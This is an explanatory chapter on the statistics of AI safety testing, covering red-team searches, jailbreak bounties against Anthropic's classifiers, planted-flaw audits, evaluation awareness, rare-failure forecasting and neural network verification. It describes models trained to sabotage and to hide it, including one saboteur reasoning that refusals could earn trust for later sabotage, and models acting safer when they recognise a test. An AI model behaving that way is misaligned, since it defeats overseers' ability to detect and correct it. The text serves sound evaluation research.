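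### Why a whole search counts as one trial

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so testers search for them instead. Let q₁ be the chance that a search reports a failure if the model has the flaw, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the model is acceptable. A search can report a failure on an acceptable model because the judge makes a mistake, or because "acceptable" allows for a few failures. A clean search multiplies the odds of a flaw by

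(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In one of Kaur's made-up examples, the search reports a failure with probability q₁ = 0.9 if the model is flawed and q₀ = 0.1 if it isn't, so a clean search divides the odds of a flaw by nine. A random test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if flawed models failed on 0.1 percent of prompts and other models on 0.05 percent. But if q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the search nearly always reports a failure whether or not there is a flaw, and a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. A high attack success rate on flawed models is therefore not enough to make a method's clean results informative.

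The formula applies to the search as a whole. A red-teamer who sends the pharmacy assistant a hundred prompts reads each reply before writing the next prompt. If she decides early that the weak point must be unusual medicines, she may send all hundred without mentioning pounds. Her prompts can all pass for the same reason, so together they count as one trial. A second trial would need another tester who starts without her notes. But two testers who learned from the same guides tend to overlook the same things, so their searches are probably not fully independent.

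Kaur thinks evaluators who misuse the method in their own favour are most likely to do so by miscounting trials this way. Someone who applied the factor of one ninth to each of a hundred prompts would be almost certain the model was safe after one afternoon of testing.

### What later searches found

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

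Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a less clear-cut case. These programs monitor the inputs and outputs of its model Claude and block material about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first search with 183 active participants. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours searching (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found one.

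A public test with eight questions about chemical weapons then ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four people did over the next two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

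The two searches almost certainly tested different systems, so the public test doesn't refute the first result. The first system was a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. No search of this kind would find a failure in a program that refused everything. The team then built an improved version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't specify which version the public attacked, but the test's subject matches the improved one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also treats the two searches as separate studies. So nobody has shown that the prototype had a universal jailbreak. The public test does refute the broader conclusion, which many readers may have drawn, that classifiers of this kind stop all universal jailbreaks.

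The first result was also weaker evidence than the thousands of hours of testing suggest. Suppose each participant counts as one trial and the prototype was exactly as easy to break as the later system, where one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. Then there was a 58 percent chance that all 183 participants would fail. If we count all four people who got past the eight questions as successes, the chance falls to 11 percent. These figures are rough, since the participants, questions and rules differed, but they show that the first search could easily have found no universal jailbreak even if the prototype was no stronger than the later system.

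The total hours spent on the first search also don't show how many participants searched for long enough to have a realistic chance of success. Anthropic's safeguards report estimates that the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Active participants in the first search averaged about 26 hours, though some surely spent much longer.

The first search found partial failures. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest one. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would already be a worrying gap. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because, it argues, a non-expert would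 need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. That is a reasonable threat model, but finding no universal jailbreak is a clean result only for that threat model and doesn't cover someone who needs the answer to one question.

One report at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues excluded it after tracing the result to a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding it is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text.

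The classifiers that Anthropic put into production in 2025 were smaller than the earlier ones and had a lower target for false alarms, and the safeguards report gives "no guarantee" that they are as robust. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a more recent search of a redesigned system. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The rule of three does not apply to the 198,000 attempts, because they belong to a much smaller number of searches. The same post mentions that an earlier "bug bounty program" found one universal jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic had used "bug bounty program" for the first search, which found none, so a reader of both posts could easily confuse the two programs.

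### Testing the search on a planted flaw

To interpret these clean results, we need to know how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. A *positive control* measures this by running the search on a model known to have the flaw. The pharmacy could prepare ten copies of its assistant, each with a different dosing error built in, and mix them with unaltered copies. If a red team that doesn't know which is which finds nine of the ten errors, the best estimate of q₁ is 0.9. The false alarms on the unaltered copies help estimate q₀, but that estimate is harder to get right because the unaltered copies may have flaws of their own.

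Kaur complains that laboratories routinely build models suitable for this purpose but almost never report the detection rate. One exception is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate the model. Another is *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which an automated agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a clean result on a new model might therefore multiply the odds of a similar flaw by anything from 0.07 to 0.65.

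Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the checks that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

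The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but the evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of conversations. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. So a clean summary from this agent would have been much weaker evidence than a clean verdict from the human and the agent together. Together, the human and the agent caught all three, but that is a small sample, compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent.

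These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and a detection rate measured on one kind of flaw may not hold for another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. How often an audit succeeded depended heavily on the training method. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made models harder to catch. Nobody knows which of these models' flaws, if any, a naturally occurring flaw would resemble. No practical search would do much better than chance at finding some planted flaws, which cryptographers call undetectable backdoors.

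### Models that recognise a test

A detection rate from a positive control can also be too high because the model under test behaves differently when something suggests that it is in a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests *evaluation awareness*. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a flawed assistant recognises every search and behaves perfectly throughout, and that otherwise each independent search finds the flaw with probability 0.9. If an assistant without the flaw always passes, k clean searches multiply the odds of a flaw by

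0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1^k.

One clean search multiplies the odds by 0.37, and three together multiply them by 0.3007. However many more searches the chain pays for, the multiplier never drops below 0.3. Kaur similarly argues, more generally, that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is in a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

There is good evidence that models carry information about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal calculations of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, which means it had a more than 70% chance of scoring a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. But a model may carry this information without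 it affecting what the model does.

The evidence about behaviour is more mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often in replies where they showed signs of recognising a test, as one would expect if tests make models look safer than they are. But this is only a correlation, and recognition was more common on some prompts than on others. A crudely worded request for a bomb recipe, for example, may both look like a test and be easy to refuse.

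*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and concluded that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly linked traits. One of the 15 correlations between different measures of it was statistically significant. Showing that a model rarely mentions being tested therefore does not show that it fails to notice, or that it behaves the same way outside tests.

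Some evaluators already discount clean results because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits that give a model an unneeded opportunity to weaken a control over itself. The report cautions that the results don't establish what the model would do in real use, partly because it may recognise the scenarios as artificial.

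Positive controls could measure how much this matters if the planted models also recognised tests. Treutlein and colleagues left that for future work, but the written reasoning of one of their saboteurs included the question "Is this real or a test?", although it had not been trained to recognise tests. The reasoning also included the point that refusing an unauthorised request might earn the model trust that it could use for sabotage later.

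The pharmacy's random sample gives the assistant few signs that it is being tested, because real customers wrote the questions. Prompts from a deliberate search usually look much less like ordinary questions, so evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for that method, which testers need to find rare failures.

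## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

When 1,000 random questions produce no overdose, the rule of three still allows for between zero and about 300 overdoses in the chain's 100,000 questions a year. The rule can't narrow this range because it uses only whether each reply passed.

An assistant can come closer to failing some of the questions it passes than others. If it writes by sampling, it may have a one in 10,000 chance of recommending an overdose in reply to one question and a one in a trillion chance in reply to another. A tester who measures these elicitation probabilities can tell apart two assistants that both passed all 1,000 questions in a test. She can also use the questions an assistant came closest to failing to estimate how it would do on many more.

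### Measuring a very small chance

It would take millions of replies to measure a probability of one in a million by sampling. There is a shortcut if the tester cares about one exact reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

P(reply) = P(token 1 | prompt) · P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) · …

Running the model once over the prompt and the reply together gives the probability of each token in the reply, given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole reply. The tester can therefore calculate the chance of "This child may take 660 milligrams" without seeing the assistant write it. But this calculation covers only one wording, and the assistant could recommend the same overdose in countless others.

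Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this shortcut for most of the experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. In some experiments, they measured only the probability of one key word, given that the model had already written the words before it. This gives higher probabilities, but it corresponds to a user who can write the beginning of the model's reply. They also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 replies per query and counted the bad ones. This method comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it takes much more compute.

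### A straight line through the ten worst prompts

Suppose the pharmacy's tester draws 1,000 questions from the same source as the questions customers will ask. Jones and colleagues' method then has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each question.
2. Keep the ten highest. The tenth highest marks roughly the top 1 percent of questions, and the highest marks the top 0.1 percent.
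3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. For each of the ten, take the share of questions that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one question in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the plot in step 4 is nearly straight at the high end. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation probabilities belong to this family. Jones and colleagues expect that they do, by analogy with the regular way language models' prediction errors shrink as training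 grows, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

Suppose the top 1 percent of questions reach a probability of 10^-6 and the top 0.1 percent reach 10^-4. Then −ln p shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line is straight on the double-logarithm scale, −ln p keeps shrinking by a third each time the fraction of questions falls by another factor of ten.

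| Share of questions | −ln p | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

If the tester had sent each of her 1,000 questions once, she would almost certainly have seen no overdose. Yet the worst of 100,000 questions is forecast to get an overdose about one time in 60.

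### Three ways to state the risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is about 1.7 percent for 100,000 questions. This risk matters most if somebody can find the worst question and keep sending it, since 41 tries would give about an even chance of at least one overdose.

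The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is the share of questions on which the assistant fails more than half the time. The line in the example gives a share of about one in 2.4 billion, though a test of 1,000 questions can hardly support a forecast so far beyond its data.

The chain probably cares most about the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries gets one reply:

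1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the line holds all the way, this comes to about 12 percent for 100,000 questions and 73 percent for a million. The aggregate risk can be high even if the assistant doesn't usually fail on any single question, because many questions each add a small chance of failure. Jones and colleagues saw this in their experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the information out. The team then made forecasts from small evaluation sets and compared them with results on much larger sets of other queries. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

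As a baseline, the team fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. This is called a *log-normal* model because it treats the logarithm of −ln p as normally distributed. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
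|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's worst-query forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Some of those misses are harmless, since a developer would hardly care whether a probability is 10^-9 or 10^-13. But a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones, and the method gives no margin of error.

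Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give false reassurance. Jones and colleagues compare the 34 percent of forecasts that were too low with the 50 percent they would expect from an unbiased method. The right comparison is arguably even higher. The forecast estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, and the largest of n random queries exceeds that level about 63 percent of the time. Even an exact estimate would therefore usually be a little too low, so a method that is too low only 34 percent of the time clearly tends to forecast too high.

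More data did not always make the baseline more accurate. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the baseline's average error for behaviour frequency rose from 3.3 to 4.0, while the line's fell slightly. A likely reason is that most of the added queries are ordinary, so they improve the bell curve's fit in the middle but do little for it at the extreme.

The experiment with repeated sampling, which used 10,000 queries and Claude 3.5 Haiku, was more realistic because it counted any reply with the key information, however the model worded it. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the larger set would contain nothing worse than the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When no evaluation query had a chance above one half but a later query did, the method forecast this 75 percent of the time.

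The team also applied the method to users who mean no harm. It generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary assistants, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For the worst case, the line had an average error of 0.06 and the baseline had an average error of 0.12. When the team averaged over several questions, the two methods did about equally well. The method can forecast answers to such questions, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

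### When the line misleads

Like a failure rate, these forecasts apply only to queries from the distribution that the tester sampled. The simulated attackers in the experiments also didn't adapt their queries to the model's replies the way real attackers do. A forecast for the worst of 90,000 such queries may greatly underestimate the risk from a person who reads each refusal and improves the next query.

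Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to chance. Suppose the top 0.1 percent of questions in the pharmacy's test had reached 10^-5 or 10^-3 instead of 10^-4. The forecast for the top 0.001 percent would then be 0.03 percent or 18 percent instead of 1.7 percent, so a hundredfold difference in the measured value would become a more than five hundredfold difference in the forecast. The actual fit uses all ten points, which reduces this effect somewhat, but one unusual question can still change the line a lot.

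Extrapolation also works only if the worst untested questions are more extreme versions of the worst tested ones. Suppose one customer in 50,000 pastes in text from a veterinary label, and the assistant then always recommends the dog's dose. A test of 1,000 questions has a 98 percent chance of containing no such question. The ten highest probabilities would then come from other causes, and a line through them would not account for this failure.

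The largest sets in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to the billions of queries that a popular model receives, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. They may be right, but nobody has checked, and a different kind of failure could appear with each tenfold increase.

### Low-probability estimation

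Related research tries to estimate one very small probability directly, instead of forecasting a maximum from a sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem *low-probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property when inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution, even if the property is too rare to show up in random sampling. In their setup, the model always picks its top-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the inputs.

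So that they could check the estimates, Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and random strings of tokens as inputs. They estimated the probability that a model's next token would be one particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

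One approach is *importance sampling*, in which the tester uses extra inputs that are likely to cause the event, then corrects for the excess. Suppose one customer question in 1,000 mentions pounds, but the pharmacy's tester makes pounds half of her 1,000 test questions. Pounds questions are then 500 times as common in the test as among customers, so each overdose on one counts as 1/500 of a failure. If she finds five, and none among the other questions, her estimate is 5/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 100,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random customer questions would probably have found no overdoses.

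Importance sampling still needs to find inputs that fail, and this can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

*Activation extrapolation* avoids the search by using the numbers inside the model. For each of 65,536 inputs, Wu and Hilton's version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the vector from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition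 than being uncorrelated.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did best, followed by the decomposition, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that need no failing input, partly because such methods might eventually detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### Choosing which errors to penalise

How well an estimator ranks depends on how the evaluator scores its errors. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

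p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is a problem for importance sampling because it returns zero whenever the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody would have those probabilities for a new model.

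Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite at zero:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to p̂.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and higher values penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. A further weight makes a tenfold error count about the same for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event.

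They also introduce an estimator, GA-AMLS, that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 10^-9 can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many artificial internal vectors, drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the model's top choice. It sets a threshold, discards the vectors that score below it, and copies the rest. It then changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It repeats this, raising the threshold each time, until the target token is the top choice, then multiplies the shares of vectors that survived each step to estimate the probability.

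On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with the roughly symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS did better than every older method on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, although its overestimates are largest for the rarest events.

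These experiments still tested something very different from the pharmacy's assistant. The inputs were random tokens instead of real questions, the outputs were single tokens, and the models were tiny. An artificial vector may also not correspond to any text that someone could type. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain, since an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

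Methods of this kind could also reduce the number of samples needed to measure small elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues did something similar in 2026. They pushed a model's internal state towards unsafe replies, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would reply unsafely to the same query.

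### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

So far the tester has known which failure she is worried about. She may also want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a kind of failure she has never seen. Suppose 2,000 random questions reveal several kinds of failure, and five of these kinds occur exactly once each. One might be the confusion over pounds, and another a daily maximum given as a single dose. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next question reveals a new kind is

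(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests) = 5/2,000 = 0.25 percent.

This works because exactly five of the 2,000 tests produced a kind of result that none of the other 1,999 did. That is 0.25 percent of the tests, and the next test has about the same chance of producing a kind not seen before. The estimate covers only new kinds. The chance of any failure is higher, because the known kinds can recur.

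Alan Turing developed the idea with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs. In 12 hours, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-reading library without a crash. But 447 of the paths that inputs took through the code had occurred only once. Dividing 447 by the number of inputs gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

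Böhme counts paths because counting only crashes would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. He also counts a crash on a known path as a new kind, so he treats the 7 in a million as an upper bound on the chance of an undiscovered crash. This bound is cautious, since the rule of three would give a limit of about 5 in 100 million if the inputs were independent draws. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to find anything new.

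Estimating *how many* kinds remain is harder. If f₁ kinds have been seen once and f₂ twice, a standard estimate of the number still unseen is about f₁²/(2f₂). If two of the pharmacy's failure kinds had occurred exactly twice, this would give 25/4, or about six. In Böhme's example, the same formula gives a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

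The 0.25 percent estimate depends on the tests being independent draws from a fixed distribution, and it applies only to future questions from that distribution. A red-teamer who follows up each success changes the probabilities as she goes, and so do many fuzzers. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for one such fuzzer, but that is weak evidence about people attacking a chatbot.

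The tester also has to sort the failures into kinds consistently. If she treats the pounds error as a separate kind for each medicine, she will count more kinds that occurred once, and the estimate will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. A judge's false alarms can raise the estimate in the same way if each one looks different from the others.

Even when all the assumptions hold, five is a small count and could easily have been three or eight. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate from N tests differs from the truth by at most

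1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 2,000 tests and γ = 0.05, this is 11.4 percentage points, so the chance of a new kind could be as high as 11.6 percent. The typical error is much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.25 points would take about four million tests. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/N. According to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), this bias depends strongly on how rare the rarest kind is.

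Testing until the estimate looks low enough is misleading for the same reason as repeating a test until it passes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound for AI testing that stays valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever she stops.

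## What formal verification proves, and for which inputs

Random samples, red-team searches and forecasts of rare failures all rely on inputs that somebody tried, so an untried input could still fail. Formal verification can rule out failures for a stated set of inputs, even an infinite one, because it analyzes the program's calculations instead of its recorded outputs. Dijkstra recommended this approach for ordinary software in 1969. Researchers can now apply it to some neural networks, a category of program that includes language models. A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers, called parameters, that come from training.

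### Checking every weight at once

Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its faulty syrup program with a small neural network that takes a child's weight and returns a dose of paracetamol. A *specification* consists of an exact set of inputs and a property that the output must have for those inputs. For this network, the inputs are all weights from 5 to 50 kilograms, and the dose must not exceed 15 milligrams per kilogram.

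The chain gives the network, the specification and a time limit to a *verifier*, a program that looks for a weight at which the dose is too high. There are three possible outcomes:

- The verifier finds such a weight. This *counterexample* is a witness for the existential claim, and anyone can check it by running the network on that weight.
- The verifier proves that no such weight exists. This establishes the universal claim for every weight from 5 to 50 kilograms, including all those that nobody will ever try.
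- The verifier gives up or runs out of time. Neither claim follows, though if it searched for a counterexample first, that search was a clean result of the ordinary kind.

A proof establishes only that the network meets its specification. If someone in the shop switches the scale to pounds, a 44-pound child enters the network as 44, and the network may return 660 milligrams. The proof is still correct, because 660 milligrams is the maximum for 44 kilograms. The proof also doesn't cover a child of 51 kilograms or establish that 15 milligrams per kilogram is the right limit. A network that returned a dose of zero for every child would also satisfy this specification.

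### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

The specification is that y must be positive for every x from 0 to 1. The simplest way to verify this is to replace x with its whole range and work out the range of each term.

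| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The first row is inconclusive because a lower bound of −0.4 allows y to be negative. That bound combines the smallest value of ReLU(x), at x = 0, with the largest value of ReLU(x − 0.5), at x = 1, and no single x produces both.

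Splitting the range at 0.5, where the second ReLU starts to return something other than zero, fixes this. The lower bound is 0.1 on each half, so y is positive for every x from 0 to 1. (On the upper half, y is in fact always 0.6, but the proof doesn't need that.)

If the constant is −0.05 instead of 0.1, the bounds on the lower half become −0.05 to 0.45, which is inconclusive again. But if the verifier evaluates the end of the range, x = 0, it gets y = −0.05, a counterexample. Random testing would also find this failure quickly, since 5 percent of the inputs fail. If the constant were −0.000001, only one input in a million would fail, and 520 random tests would miss the failure more than 99.9 percent of the time. The verifier would still find it just as fast by evaluating x = 0.

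Larger verifiers also alternate between computing bounds and splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. Many replace the simple ranges with sloping lines that bound each ReLU in terms of its input. This accounts for both terms depending on the same x, so the bounds are tighter and the verifier needs fewer splits.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proven. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A complete verifier isn't necessarily sound, since a program that answered "proven" to every question would be complete by this definition. The method in the first row of the table is sound but incomplete, since it can't decide whether y stays positive. Adding splits can make it complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has fixed which ReLUs are zero, only additions and multiplications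 by constants remain, and standard methods solve those exactly.

Two entries in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, show that a verifier can have one of these properties without another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that makes the output worse. If that fails, it computes bounds without splitting and returns "unknown" if they are inconclusive.

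Finding a failure usually takes much simpler methods than proving that there is none. In the competition's main part, SuperSimple, a basic tool that does not split, found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which does split, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple therefore found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs.

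The other entry, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It samples many inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs for worse ones, and reports the property as proven if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". They show only that the search found no violation, although the tool reports them with the same word that other tools use for a proof.

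### Why verification can take so long

Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations to check. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. The worked example has up to four combinations. Because x is never negative, the first ReLU always passes its input on, which leaves only two to check. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out most combinations in this way.

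In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, checking a proposed solution is fast, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes logical puzzles as ReLU networks. Each puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that must all hold. The network can produce a particular output exactly when some assignment of the variables solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and despite decades of attempts, nobody has found a method that always does so.

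This result is about the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLUs, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough. It could ignore many of the ReLUs altogether. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size of the largest networks earlier methods had handled.

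### Certified accuracy

Most specifications for image classifiers cover a small region around one image. The CIFAR-10 collection, for example, contains photographs in ten categories, each stored as 3,072 colour values (32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel). A typical specification takes one photograph of a cat and requires the network to classify every image as "cat" if each of its colour values is within 2 steps of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. This property is called *local robustness*.

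A proof of local robustness covers a huge number of images that nobody has tried, but they all look almost exactly like the original photograph. The region spans at most 4 of the 255 steps in each of 3,072 directions, which is less than one part in 10^5,500 of all possible images. That fraction exaggerates how much the proof leaves out, because nearly all the other images look like random noise. But another photograph of the same cat, taken a second later, will almost certainly lie outside the region.

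*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.54 percent of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent.

If the verifier is sound, the proofs hold for every input in the small regions around those 66.04 percent of images. For new photographs, the figure is a sample statistic like any other failure rate. If the 10,000 images were drawn at random from the photographs that users will send, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of new photographs that would get a certificate is about 65.1 to 67.0 percent.

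Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier can run. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it failed to settle 6.58 percent of the images for this network. The network could therefore be locally robust on anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 percent of the test images. A wider version of the same network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28 percent, but 14.33 percent of its images were unsettled, so it could be locally robust on as many as 74.61 percent. Someone who chose between the two by certified accuracy might pick the less robust network because it was easier to verify.

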